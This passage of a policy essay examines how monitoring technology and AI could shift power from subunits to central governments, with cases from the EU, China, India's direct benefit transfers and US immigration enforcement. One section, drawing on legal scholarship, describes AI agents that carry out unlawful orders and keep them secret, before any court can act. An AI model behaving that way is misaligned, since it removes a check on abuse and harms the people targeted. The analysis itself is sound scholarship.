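The EU is a poor test of the strong version of the claim. Its member states hold almost all the force and have kept a great deal of authority, as that version would predict. But they also have legal protections, since every member must approve a change to the treaties and any member can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. This makes it hard to tell whether national armies also help to protect the states' authority.

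The broad version fits the EU better. Governments have given up most control over enforcement where a small central staff can deal with a limited number of large companies, but have kept command where the work takes thousands of officers on the ground, as at the borders. However, they agreed to these transfers, and bank supervision required a unanimous vote. The pattern so far shows what governments are willing to delegate, which may differ from what a hostile central authority could take.

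The same dependence protected Hungary's government while it broke rules it had helped to make. Asylum seekers, who had no vote in Hungary, suffered most, much as Black southerners did when Washington left enforcement of the Reconstruction amendments to local sheriffs. The EU could deduct €1 million a day from Hungary's funds. But it had no officers who could register an asylum claim at the Serbian border without Hungary's consent, whereas Eisenhower could eventually send paratroopers to Little Rock.

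## The cost of watching from the centre as a reason to share power

The EU knew what Hungary was doing at its border, but many central governments cannot tell what citizens or local officials are doing. A ruler who cannot see what is happening in a province has to leave many decisions to someone who can. If this is a main reason centres share power, a technology that makes monitoring easy could weaken the subunits without any change in the law or in their police forces.

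### Local knowledge and legible societies

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper, for example, may know which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics sent to a central board leave out such details, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the people familiar with the circumstances should make the decisions.

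Hayek was arguing against central economic planning, not for federations. His alternative was a market, in which people learn from prices what others need, and a state government is not a market. An official in Sacramento may know as little as one in Washington about a village near the Oregon border. Hayek's argument supports leaving decisions to someone local, but that could be a mayor or a shopkeeper rather than the government of a state with 39 million people.

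In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called a society "legible" when officials can understand it from their records, and he showed that states often changed how people lived to make society more legible. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take permanent surnames from a printed catalogue, which made taxpayers easier to trace. Scott also warned that an arrangement can be easy to record and still work badly. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species that they could count easily, and later plantings grew poorly.

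Scott's examples suggest that how hard it is to monitor from the centre depends on policy as well as technology. A centre can make monitoring easier by requiring people to register, carry identity numbers and file standard forms, and a subunit can sometimes make it harder by keeping its records in a form that nobody else can use.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate. But a superior who has not looked into a matter might choose something worse than the subordinate's proposal, so she approves it as long as their aims are not too far apart. The paper's examples of superior and subordinate include a board and its managers, and a supranational authority and a country.

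Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry learns enough to choose for itself in 2 cases out of 10, while a local official knows what he wants in 8 out of 10. The ministry decides its 20 per cent of cases and, in the other 80 per cent, accepts the official's proposal if he has one, so he decides 64 per cent of the total. If cheaper monitoring lets the ministry learn enough in 9 cases out of 10, his share falls to 8 per cent, although no rule has changed. It would probably fall further, since an official who expects a superior to overrule him has less reason to investigate.

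This best describes subunits that work under central instructions, as the German Länder do when they act on federal commission. Even a well-informed centre has no right to overrule a subunit that has its own formal authority, though better information may tempt the centre to do the work itself.

### When direct rule is worth the cost

In a simple model, the centre can either delegate or rule directly. If it delegates, local officials sometimes follow their own aims, and the centre loses something it values. If it rules directly, it must pay for monitoring and then for any physical action, such as sending an inspector. Direct rule is better for the centre when monitoring and physical action together cost less than the loss from delegating.

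The figures below are invented dollar amounts per case. They count the subunit's own staff as costing the centre nothing and exclude the cost of setting up new offices.

| Task | Loss if the centre delegates | Physical action | Direct rule with monitoring at $60 | Direct rule with monitoring at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a benefit | 40 | 5 | 65: delegate | 11: rule directly |
| Inspecting a factory | 40 | 30 | 90: delegate | 36: rule directly |
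| Arresting someone at home | 40 | 200 | 260: delegate | 206: delegate |

The centre's choice changes when monitoring costs less than the loss minus the cost of physical action. That threshold is $35 for the benefit and $10 for the factory. The arrest has no such threshold, because even if monitoring were free, the centre would pay $200 to avoid a $40 loss.

Physical action, such as an arrest, costs much less per case if most people comply. If 1 case in 100 ends in a $200 arrest, arrests cost an average of $2 a case, so direct rule becomes attractive once monitoring is cheap. This may be why central governments find it easier to collect income tax from employers, or to regulate large banks, than to find people who are hiding.

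The centre's loss from delegating can also grow. If a state stops cooperating entirely and the centre values each arrest at $300, direct rule is worthwhile even if monitoring costs $60. The federal operation in Minneapolis looks more like this case than a result of new technology, since the administration wanted the arrests badly enough to send thousands of agents.

When monitoring is cheap, the centre can also keep the local officials and watch them more closely. Suppose it can check their benefit decisions for $2 a case, which reduces its loss from $40 to $5. Supervised delegation then costs $7, less than the $11 for direct rule. The subunit keeps its offices, staff and legal duties but loses most of its discretion. A study that counted only the powers a centre had formally taken over would miss this change.

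### Visible harvests in Egypt and Mesopotamia

Mayshar, Moav and Neeman (2017), in *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions*, use a similar idea to explain why ancient Egypt had a strong central state while Mesopotamia mostly did not. In their model, a farmer may work hard or shirk. Either shirking or bad luck can cause a poor crop, and the landlord or state has only an imperfect signal of which. If the signal is unreliable, evicting farmers for poor crops would punish too many who had worked hard, so the state relies on rewards. With a more reliable signal, it can threaten eviction and offer smaller rewards.

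In their numerical example, an average harvest is worth 1 unit. With an unreliable signal, the farmer keeps 0.70 and the state collects 0.30. A perfect signal raises the state's share by roughly a quarter, to 0.37, and leaves the farmer with about 0.63.

They then add a governor who collects a district's revenue and may report a bad year when the year was good. If the king cannot check the report, he has to leave the governor in office and let him keep a large share of the revenue. If the king can check it, he may dismiss governors whose reports look false, and he lets governors keep a smaller share.

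Egypt's farmland depended on the height of the Nile flood, which officials recorded from the third millennium BCE. Conditions were much the same across each flooded basin, so anyone who knew the flood level could roughly estimate the harvest. In the early Old Kingdom, governors' posts were not hereditary, and the king could take them back. In southern Mesopotamia, farming relied on an intricate canal system whose day-to-day workings only local managers understood. A conqueror still needed a defeated city's elite to collect its revenue. Sargon of Akkad united the region in about 2350 BCE, but his state lasted less than two centuries, and the next lasted about a century. In the north, rain-fed farms on uneven land were hard to assess even from nearby, and city-states stayed small.

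Mayshar and colleagues' theory fits the three civilisations well, but they did not test it statistically, and they acknowledge that other explanations may also be true. Mann, for instance, thought the deserts around the Nile kept farmers from escaping the state. The river also made it easier to move inspectors and grain, which helped the state act physically as well as monitor, and we cannot tell from Egypt which mattered more. Mayshar and colleagues also assume that the ruler already has a monopoly of force, so their model leaves out governors with armies.

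When the price of coltan rose in eastern Congo, rival armed groups stopped fighting in the areas that mined it and one group took control. A rise in the price of gold did not have this effect. Coltan ore is bulky and hard to hide, whereas miners can hide gold from whoever is taxing it.

### Pollution monitors in Chinese cities

China offers a more direct test, because its central government introduced a monitoring technology city by city. China is a unitary state, so its cities lack the legal protection that federal subunits have, but their leaders have some of the same reasons to mislead the centre. The central government judges these leaders partly on air quality, and closing factories to improve it hurts local growth.

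In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) compared reported pollution just before and after the day each city's monitoring became automatic. Air quality should not change abruptly on that day, so a jump in the figures suggests false reporting beforehand. Across 654 comparisons, reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles, rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that residents had been taking too few precautions.

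The monitors thus gave the centre and the public information that local officials had withheld. But officials soon learned to influence the readings. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, report that some cities sprayed water near the sensors, and that officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government took nearly 1,500 stations away from the cities. It did not have enough specialists to run them, so it hired six private firms and assigned each to a group of cities.

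Cities then began giving other work to the firms that ran their monitors. The probability that a city had done so rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent, and the rise came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. After such a contract, pollution readings at the stations fell but satellite measurements did not change, and officials penalised fewer polluters near the stations. Fisman and colleagues calculate that in these cities the contracts undid 65 to 130 per cent of the improvement from the 2016 reform. The estimate is rough because cities chose when to offer contracts, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the gap between station and satellite readings.

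Both studies fit the model if monitoring cost includes what the centre spends on keeping the monitors honest. An automatic sensor makes each reading cheap, but somebody still has to visit it, clean it and notice tampering such as the cotton. If that person depends on the local government for work, the centre has moved the problem of trust from one agent to another. The satellites helped because no city could tamper with them, though Fisman and colleagues note that satellite measurements are much less precise.

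### Plant managers and headquarters

New technology can also give more power to the people being watched. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of nurses, who can use good diagnostic tools to treat patients who once needed a doctor. Its example of the opposite effect is ambassadors, who once had to decide on war and peace because a letter home took too long, and who lost that independence when communication became faster.

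Their theory is that organisations weigh the difficulty of knowing an answer against the difficulty of asking someone else. Technology that makes knowledge easier to acquire lets people lower down solve more problems themselves, while technology that makes communication easier lets them refer more upwards.

They tested this on American and European manufacturers by comparing data on the firms' software with interviews about how much plant managers could decide without headquarters on investment, hiring, new products and sales. Plant managers tended to have more autonomy in firms with planning software, which gathers production, stock and financial data in one system, and less in firms with internal networks. The effects were modest. A rise of about 20 percentage points in the use of planning software was associated with an increase in autonomy of 0.038 standard deviations, and a similar rise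 in internal networks with a fall of 0.040.

Firms that already trust their managers might buy different software. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used firms' distance from Walldorf, the German town where the planning-software company SAP has its headquarters. Firms nearby were more likely to have adopted planning software for reasons unrelated to how they treated their managers. Bloom and colleagues also used differences in national telecoms prices in a similar way for internal networks. The results pointed in the same direction, although the estimate for SAP's own software has a wide margin of error.

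A plant manager has no constitution to rely on, so the result does not apply directly to a governor. But it counts against the assumption that any improvement in computing favours the centre.

### What AI makes cheaper

Governments hold far more records, reports and camera footage than their staff can review. AI lowers the cost of reviewing them. Suppose a ministry receives a million local case files a year. An official who reads 20 a day for 220 days gets through 4,400, so reading them all takes about 227 officials. At $70,000 each, that costs about $16 million, or $16 a file. If a language model reads a file for 10 cents, reading them all would cost $100,000. A ministry that used to sample one file in a hundred could then read every one.

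Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralisation in two ways. It turns some knowledge that people could not easily write down into data that a headquarters can copy, for example by learning from recordings of skilled workers. It also increases how much information a headquarters can process at once. In their model, central ownership is certain to be better if coordination multiplies the value of local effort by more than a certain amount. For a headquarters with 50 branches, where a manager's effort is worth a fifth as much without headquarters as with it, that threshold is about 6 if headquarters can process information from only 10 branches, and 1.2 if it can process information from all 50.

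Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take their historical examples from retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. These systems predate today's AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave later research to test whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions. They also cite the growing market share of large firms, which is weaker evidence because a large firm can still give its managers wide discretion.

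AI can resemble either technology that Bloom and colleagues studied. A county clerk who asks a chatbot to explain a complicated benefit rule can settle a claim without calling the capital, much as the nurse can treat a patient without the doctor. A ministry that receives a daily summary of every clerk's decisions is closer to the foreign office with a telegraph. If a central system approves the claim by itself, the clerk has nothing to decide. *India's digital payments* raise that possibility on a large scale.

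The same software can therefore shift power either way, depending on who receives its output. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) proposes measuring this in firms by asking whether AI recommendations go to the worker or to a supervisor. It argues that access to expert knowledge flattens a hierarchy only if the organisation also gives workers the authority to act on it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that chooses which options to present can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal right to sign off. A central ministry that configures the system a state's officials use may therefore influence their decisions without giving them orders.

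### Scarce attention and missing knowledge

Even after an AI has read every file, the ministry must still check the ones it flags. Suppose that 1 per cent of the ministry's million files conceal a violation. The AI catches 90 per cent of these, or 9,000, and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the honest files, or 39,600. The ministry then has 48,600 files to check, of which about four out of five are false alarms. Investigators who complete two a day would need a staff of about 110. AI agents could do some of the checking from other records, but they could not visit a factory or a family. Aghion and Tirole make the related point that superiors who take on too many activities end up approving proposals they have not examined.

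Some of the relevant facts may also be unrecorded. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) distinguishes solving a known optimisation problem, which more computing power can help with, from discovering scattered knowledge that people often cannot put into words. Better sensors and transcripts can make this knowledge easier to discover, but local officials who know what the centre measures can neglect what it does not measure.

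Close monitoring may even reduce the amount of local knowledge that exists. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates investigate less when a superior is likely to overrule them. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people who rely on AI agents learn less for themselves and so add less to shared knowledge. If the same holds in government, a centre could gradually lose the local expertise that its own systems learned from. This is a theoretical possibility, and a centre might accept the loss in exchange for more control.

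Small governments can use these tools too. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb points out that AI could also pass expertise from headquarters to the branches. A franchise owner might no longer need the parent company to forecast demand or manage stock. Goldfarb expects access to spread quickly, noting that 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. The small German towns that struggle to hire programmers would likewise have less reason to depend on a central platform.

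How AI affects a subunit's position depends on why delegation was working badly for the centre. If local offices made mistakes because they lacked expertise, AI could reduce those mistakes, giving the centre less reason to take over. If the subunit disagreed with the centre's policy, the same tools would make it better at pursuing its own aims, and the centre would have more reason to bypass it.

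## India's digital identity and direct payments as a route around the states

In the delegation model, paying benefits was one of the tasks the centre took over once monitoring became easy, because payment takes almost no physical action. India has tried this, and its central government can send money directly to hundreds of millions of people, although the states still run most of the offices those people deal with.

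### Identity numbers and bank accounts

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that a central agency has issued to Indian residents since 2010. The agency has issued more than 1.4 billion numbers and stores each person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. In 2014 the centre began a drive to open basic bank accounts for people who had none, which has produced more than 550 million accounts.

Direct benefit transfers use a list that links each Aadhaar number to a bank account. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's retail payment systems, keeps the list. According to DBT Bharat, the government's office for these transfers, the central payment system checks a beneficiary's number against the list before registering them. A ministry can then pay the person without the money passing through a state treasury or a village official.

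The centre moves roughly 7 trillion rupees (about 80 billion dollars) a year this way, counting subsidised goods as well as cash. But some transfers still start with a state. When the centre and a state share a programme's cost, the central bank can pay both shares directly to the recipient, but only after a state agency sends it a payment file, according to the CGA, the central accounts office.

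### One farmer's payment

PM-KISAN, a scheme the centre launched in February 2019 and funds entirely, pays landowning farm families 6,000 rupees (about 70 dollars) a year in three instalments. The March 2026 instalment paid 93.2 million farmers a total of 186.4 billion rupees, according to PIB's *22nd Instalment of PM-KISAN* (2026), a government press paper.

The steps below follow a payment in Bihar. They combine the official process in NIC's *PM-KISAN* with the account in *Pradhan Mantri Kisan Samman Nidhi Yojana*, a report by India's national auditor, the CAG.

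| Step | Who does it | Can the state stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Apply online | Farmer | Yes, by leaving applications unprocessed |
| Confirm that the applicant farms | State agriculture coordinator | Yes |
| Check the land record | State circle officer | Yes |
| Approve the name and upload it | State district and headquarters officials | Yes |
| Check Aadhaar, income tax and pension records | Central website | No |
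| Check the bank account | Central payment system | No |
| Sign the request for payment | State | Yes |
| Order and make the payment | Central ministry and banks | No |

Farmers can also apply on the central website, but these applications can still depend on the state. Bihar did not process them, and told the auditors that the farmers should apply again on its own site.

The centre's checks work only where it has its own records. Using tax data, it found 48,366 income-tax payers among Bihar's 8.25 million registered farmers, but only after they had received an average of four instalments each. It had no similar way to check who owned land. The auditors examined 841 recipients and found that 610 had no land in their own name. Some circle officers had accepted family trees as evidence, so many of the 610 may have been farming land still registered to a parent or grandparent.

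Bihar had computerised the land records of 95 per cent of its villages, but had not linked them to Aadhaar, so nobody could use them to check applications. The centre is now paying states to create farmer identity numbers linked to land records, and aims to cover 110 million farmers by 2027. Once those links exist, software could do much of the circle officer's check, although state officials would still have to record each sale and inheritance.

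### West Bengal's refusal

West Bengal stayed out of PM-KISAN when it began. Hasan reports that Mamata Banerjee, then chief minister, wanted the money to pass through her government. A year after the launch, West Bengal was the only state not taking part, according to Firstpost.

The centre could not pay the farmers without her cooperation. Times of India's *Rs 19,457cr disbursed through PM-Kisan to 9.5 crore farmers during lockdown* (2020) reports that nearly 7 million farmers in the state received nothing during the 2020 lockdown because the state had not verified their details. About 4.1 million farmers eventually registered themselves on the central website, but the centre still asked the state for verified data, according to LatestLY. The same report puts the unpaid money at 96.6 billion rupees, which works out at seven instalments per farmer.

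Banerjee changed course around the end of 2020, a few months before a state election. The two governments then blamed each other for the delay. In February 2021 she said the centre was not paying farmers whose names her government had already verified (Udayavani's *Centre not disbursing funds under PM-Kisan scheme to Bengal farmers* (2021)). The first payments reached more than 700,000 farmers that May, just after she won the election. By March 2022 the centre had paid 4.6 million farmers, according to the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Implementation of PM-KISAN Yojana in West Bengal* (2022).

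Control of verification therefore let West Bengal block the scheme for more than two years, which supports the broad version of the claim. The state could not change the scheme, though, since the money still went directly to farmers once it joined. Blocking the scheme also hurt the state's own residents, although Banerjee's government ran a smaller farm payment of its own. The centre could also reject names. Udayavani's *Bengal writes to Centre questioning exclusion of 9.5 lakh farmers* (2021) reports that the state complained in August 2021 that the centre had left out 950,000 farmers.

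### How the government counts its savings

A 2025 report that the government promoted estimated that direct transfers had saved 3.48 trillion rupees (about 40 billion dollars) up to March 2023, more than half of it from food subsidies. Much of the total comes from multiplying the number of names officials removed from benefit lists by the value of the benefit. This method assumes that every removed name was fake or belonged to someone ineligible.

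Evidence from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, suggests that many cancelled ration cards belonged to real households. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tried to trace a sample of households whose cards the state had cancelled between 2016 and 2018, and found about nine in ten. Some of these households may have been ineligible or held a second card.

Price changes can also look like savings. The government had linked a fall of about 233 billion rupees in the cooking-gas subsidy to direct transfers. In 2016 the national auditor found that about 92 per cent of the fall came from lower subsidy rates, which followed world prices, and the rest came from people buying fewer subsidised cylinders.

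### Less theft and more exclusion

Randomised experiments give better evidence, because they compare places with and without a reform at the same time. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar ran one in Andhra Pradesh, which they describe in *Building State Capacity* (2016). The state government was introducing biometric smartcards to pay wages under the national rural employment scheme. Village bank agents would check a worker's fingerprint and hand over the cash. The government let the researchers randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts with 19 million people received the system.

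After two years, only about half of the payments in the chosen subdistricts used the cards, but workers there spent about a fifth less time collecting their pay, and households reported earning 24 per cent more from the scheme. Government spending did not rise, so the extra money must have come from what officials or others had been stealing. The share that went missing fell by about 13 percentage points, from 31 per cent. The researchers found no loss of access to the scheme, probably because people without a working card could still get paid.

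Jharkhand was stricter. From 2016, ration shops in randomly chosen subdistricts had to match customers' fingerprints with Aadhaar before selling them subsidised grain. The same three economists report in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) that this did not reduce theft. Shopkeepers could still check a customer's fingerprints and then hand over less than the full ration. The roughly 23 per cent of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost a tenth of their benefits on average.

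In 2017 Jharkhand began using electronic sales records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and reduced deliveries accordingly. Theft then fell sharply, but so did the amount of grain families received. That reduction accounted for between a fifth and a third of the government's savings. These findings are less certain because the state made the change everywhere at once.

A third experiment changed how money reached village councils in Bihar. Councils used to get advances for the employment scheme through block and district officials. In 69 of 195 blocks, councils could instead draw money as they needed it, after entering each worker's name and wages in a central database. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues found in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (2020) that spending fell by 24 per cent but employment did not. The official records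 contained fewer fake households and officials' personal wealth fell by about 10 per cent, but wages arrived later.

The experiments suggest that fingerprint checks exclude people mainly when they have no other way to claim, and that reducing theft depends on what the government does with the data. They provide less evidence about federalism, because state governments ran all three programmes. A state can use such systems to control its own local officials, just as the centre can use them to control a state.

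### Credit for the money

Yamini Aiyar and Louise Tillin argue in *"One Nation," BJP, and the Future of Indian Federalism* (2020) that direct transfers help the centre claim political credit as well as administrative control. State leaders used to share the credit for welfare because their officials delivered it, but a farmer who gets a text message about a PM-KISAN payment is likely to thank the Prime Minister. Rajeshwari Deshpande, Tillin and K. K. Kailash found some support for this in a survey taken after the 2019 election, in which voters were more likely than in 2014 to credit the centre for welfare schemes. Aiyar also worries that people come to see themselves as recipients of a leader's generosity rather than as citizens with rights.

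Supporters of direct transfers reply that the old system left poor people dependent on local patrons. In 1985 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi said that only 15 paise of each rupee meant for the poor reached them, and Modi often repeats the remark. A worker whose village head controls her wages has good reason not to offend him. In Andhra Pradesh about nine in ten workers preferred the smartcards. A follow-up study in 2023 found that the earnings of households eligible for the scheme rose by 14 per cent, mostly from other jobs. Private employers had to pay more because workers had a more reliable alternative.

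Both arguments can be true, since a payment that weakens a village boss may also strengthen the Prime Minister. But states can compete for the credit by making their own direct payments. Telangana began paying farmers directly in 2018, before PM-KISAN, and West Bengal has paid millions of women a monthly allowance since 2021.

### Four years without the employment scheme

A 2005 law known as MGNREGA promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. The centre paid all the wages of unskilled workers, while states and village councils organised the work. Households that took part got only 38 to 52 days a year on average, according to Deccan Chronicle's *MGNREGS Workdays Hit Decade Low of 43 in FY26* (2026).

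In March 2022 the centre stopped sending West Bengal money for the scheme, citing corruption. Its inspectors had found irregularities in several districts, but the freeze also stopped work in places where they had found none. In 2024 the state used its own funds to pay overdue wages to more than two million workers. The Calcutta High Court ordered the centre to restart the scheme from August 2025 but allowed it to impose special conditions to prevent fraud. The Supreme Court dismissed the centre's appeal that October.

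Work resumed only in June 2026, the month after the BJP took over the state government. ProKerala's *Central projects and schemes stalled in Bengal since 2022 being relaunched* (2026) reports that other central programmes in the state, including rural roads and housing, also restarted. As in Hungary, withheld funding resumed after voters changed the government. The centre had needed West Bengal's land records to pay farmers under PM-KISAN, but in this case the state needed the centre's money, and even a court order did not quickly restore it.

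### The law that replaced it

In December 2025 Parliament replaced MGNREGA with a law known as VB-G RAM G, which took effect on 1 July 2026. It raises the guarantee to 125 days and lets states suspend work for up to 60 days a year during sowing and harvest. It also calls for biometric checks and the use of AI to detect fraud.

The larger change is that most states must now pay 40 per cent of the cost, including wages. The centre also sets each state's allocation in advance, and a state that spends more must cover the excess itself. Activists therefore calculate that some states could pay nearly 90 per cent if they provided all 125 days (Nitnaware, in *States may have to bear up to 90% of VB-GRAMG cost*). Sangeetha G (2026), in *VB G RAM G*, cites a brokerage analyst's estimate that the states' total spending will rise fourfold this financial year, to 353 billion rupees (about 4 billion dollars).

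Employment fell by half in the first month:

| | July 2025, old law | July 2026, new law |
|---|---|---|
| Days of work | 153.3 million | 76.7 million |
| Households that got work | 14.2 million | 6.9 million |
| Days per household | 10.8 | 11.1 |

The totals come from Outlook India's *India's Rural Jobs Plunge Under New Scheme* (2026). The last row, calculated from them, shows that the whole fall came from fewer households getting work. The government says it offered work to more than 98 per cent of households that asked, but that figure depends on local officials recording every request. Central officials blamed the fall partly on a pause for sowing and delays in changing systems, according to the business news site Moneycontrol Hindi (2026).

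The new law probably explains only part of the fall. Sangeetha G's analyst found that employment in April to June, before the law began, was already at a 12-year low for those months. Kerala had 15.5 million fewer days of work between April and August than a year earlier, according to the newspaper Mathrubhumi, but the old law still applied for three of those five months. The average daily wage for those who found work rose by about 10 per cent.

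West Bengal has fared differently because it started from almost nothing. In November its BJP chief minister, Suvendu Adhikari, said that 2.2 million people had work under the scheme and that the state was on course for 220 million person-days of work, according to webindia123's *West Bengal CM reviews rural employment schemes, targets 22 crore person-days* (2026). Officials had removed 3.1 million names while checking workers against Aadhaar and issued a million new job cards. Nobody has published how many of the removed names belonged to real workers.

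Adhikari's government agrees with the centre and has its money, but still depends on village councils to run the projects. Adhikari complained that political opponents controlled the councils, and announced a new state law and 7,190 new posts in the department that oversees them.

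## Whether AI could replace the cooperation of local police and officials

India's government can pay a farmer directly, but it still relies on local officials to confirm who owns a field and on village councils to organise public works. AI raises the possibility that a central government could do without such people. The argument has four premises:

1. To apply a law, a government has to find the people it covers, decide each case and act on the decision.
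2. The centre of a federation has too few staff to do all this, so it relies on the subunits' police and officials, who can refuse.
3. AI can find people and decide cases, and machines may eventually be able to act on the decisions.
4. If the centre needs nobody's help, nobody can check it by refusing to help.

If all four are true, a subunit could no longer protect itself by refusing to enforce, although its legal powers would stay the same. If AI could find people and decide cases but not make arrests, the centre would still need people to make them, but perhaps few enough to hire them itself.

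### Officials who might refuse

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that practical limits have restrained US presidents more than constitutional limits have, and that AI removes the practical ones. No president can follow what nearly 3 million federal employees are doing, so officials have had room to delay or misread instructions. Software trained on a president's speeches and orders could compare every memo and draft decision with his likely wishes.

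Rozenshtein also describes "perfect enforcement", in which the government pursues every violation. Agencies have never had the staff to do this, and Congress set harsh penalties expecting officials to overlook minor cases. He imagines a president ordering a single system that identifies every visa overstay and generates an enforcement action for each. He thinks courts might allow this because it would treat identical violations the same way. But in his example immigration officers still carry out the system's millions of directives, so the system automates only finding violations and deciding how to respond.

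*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) considers AI agents that take over officials' jobs. A human official may refuse an unlawful order because a later president could prosecute her, or because she thinks the order is wrong. She may also tell a journalist about it. By default, an agent built to obey and keep secrets would not refuse the order or disclose it, and might carry it out before a court could intervene.

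Governments draw their police and soldiers from the population, so a government that treats people badly enough risks having its forces disobey, or stand aside during a revolt. Automated forces would reduce that risk, and automated surveillance could help the government stop protests before they spread.

These arguments mostly concern checks inside the central government, and their implications for subunits are mixed. Landau and colleagues valued state officials because a president cannot dismiss them. If obedient software replaced federal officials who might have refused orders, state officials would make up a larger share of the people who could still refuse. But the software would also let the federal government do more with its own staff, so a state's refusal would matter less.

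AI could also make a subunit's own administration easier to take over. When Papen removed Prussia's ministers in 1932, he needed the ministries' officials to keep working, and they could in principle have refused. If a state ran its benefit offices with AI agents, a federal commissioner who gained control of the system could direct the agents without persuading officials to cooperate.

### ELITE and ImmigrationOS

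ICE already uses software to help find people. In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described one such tool, Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), developed by the data-analysis company Palantir. The *AI Use Case Inventory* of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, describes it much more narrowly.

| | Press reports and testimony | DHS's description |
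|---|---|---|
| **Output** | A map of possible targets, a dossier on each and a confidence score for each address | Leads with addresses that AI has extracted from documents |
| **Data** | Addresses from the health department, other government databases, data brokers and the internet | Criminal records such as rap sheets and warrants, and ICE data from several sources |
| **Use** | Finding individuals and choosing areas with many possible targets | Giving officers leads to check before they act |

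Both accounts could be partly true. The inventory covers AI, and ELITE may use AI only to read addresses from documents, while ordinary software draws the map. If so, much of what worries ELITE's critics comes from combining databases, which doesn't require advanced AI.

The description has legal consequences. Agencies must manage the risks of a federal AI system more strictly if it is "high impact", meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. DHS applied this label to 35 law-enforcement uses for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), but decided that ELITE did not qualify.

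Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) note in *From Records to Raids* that the public still lacks basic facts about ELITE's accuracy, data sources and role in arrests. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that DHS never published a legally required privacy assessment and that ICE gave new employees access before they had passed background checks.

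Testimony from an Oregon court case gives a better idea of how officers use the map. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026), a critical blog post about the leaked user guide, quotes an ICE official who said that officers would not visit a house with one possible target and a 10 per cent chance that the person lived there, but would go somewhere denser. To use invented numbers, officers could expect to find 10 people in a building with 20 possible targets, each with a 50 per cent chance of living there, compared with 0.1 at the house. This calculation matters only because ICE has a limited number of officers to send.

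Palantir also supplies ImmigrationOS, a platform for setting enforcement priorities, tracking people who leave voluntarily and managing cases. Tech Policy Press' *Why Palantir's ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law* calls it a platform for "end-to-end automated enforcement", though people still make the arrests. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not establish whether ELITE is part of ImmigrationOS or a separate product.

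### Records the states have already shared

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, a reply to Rozenshtein, DiNapoli (2026) argues that AI will strengthen presidents mainly by bringing information up to them rather than by sending their preferences down. The effect on the states would depend on which of their records the federal government can access.

In *Data Sanctuaries*, Lee argues that the federal government can already reach so many state databases that states have much less power to refuse than they had under the fugitive slave laws. A sheriff who lends deputies to ICE has fewer for other work, so he notices their absence and can call them back. A state that shares a database still has its own copy, and later officials may not know about the agreement. Lee also draws on the legal scholar Bridget Fahey to argue that data become more valuable when combined, which favours whichever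 government can combine the most.

Alameda County in California shows how this can happen unnoticed. Its sheriff advertised a policy of no contact with ICE, but the county received more than $1 million from a federal programme that helps pay for jailing some undocumented immigrants. To qualify, jails must collect information about immigration status.

States also collect sensitive data to run joint programmes. They send the federal health department records on everyone enrolled in Medicaid, and in 2025 the department began giving some of these records to immigration authorities. About twenty states sued. A federal judge blocked the use of their data that August, but in December he allowed the department to share basic details such as addresses. The states could hardly have refused to send the records without leaving Medicaid.

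Private companies provide another route. Flock Safety's cameras read licence plates in more than 6,000 American cities, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026). Local users and federal agencies have got around state limits on this data by sharing it informally. Lee describes a Texas police officer who searched a network of more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had allegedly sought an abortion. The search covered cameras in states where abortion is legal, so one state's data may help another state, as well as the federal government, act against the first state's policies.

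In 2025 ICE made far fewer jail arrests in the states that refused its requests to hold people, even though it still received fingerprints from their jails. Lee therefore goes too far in calling sanctuary policies "largely meaningless".

Copied records also go out of date. About 8 per cent of Americans move each year, so roughly 15 per cent of the addresses in a file would be wrong after two years. A state that stops sharing records therefore regains some of its leverage, unless the federal government can get new addresses from tax records, data brokers or cameras.

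### Finding people and deciding their cases

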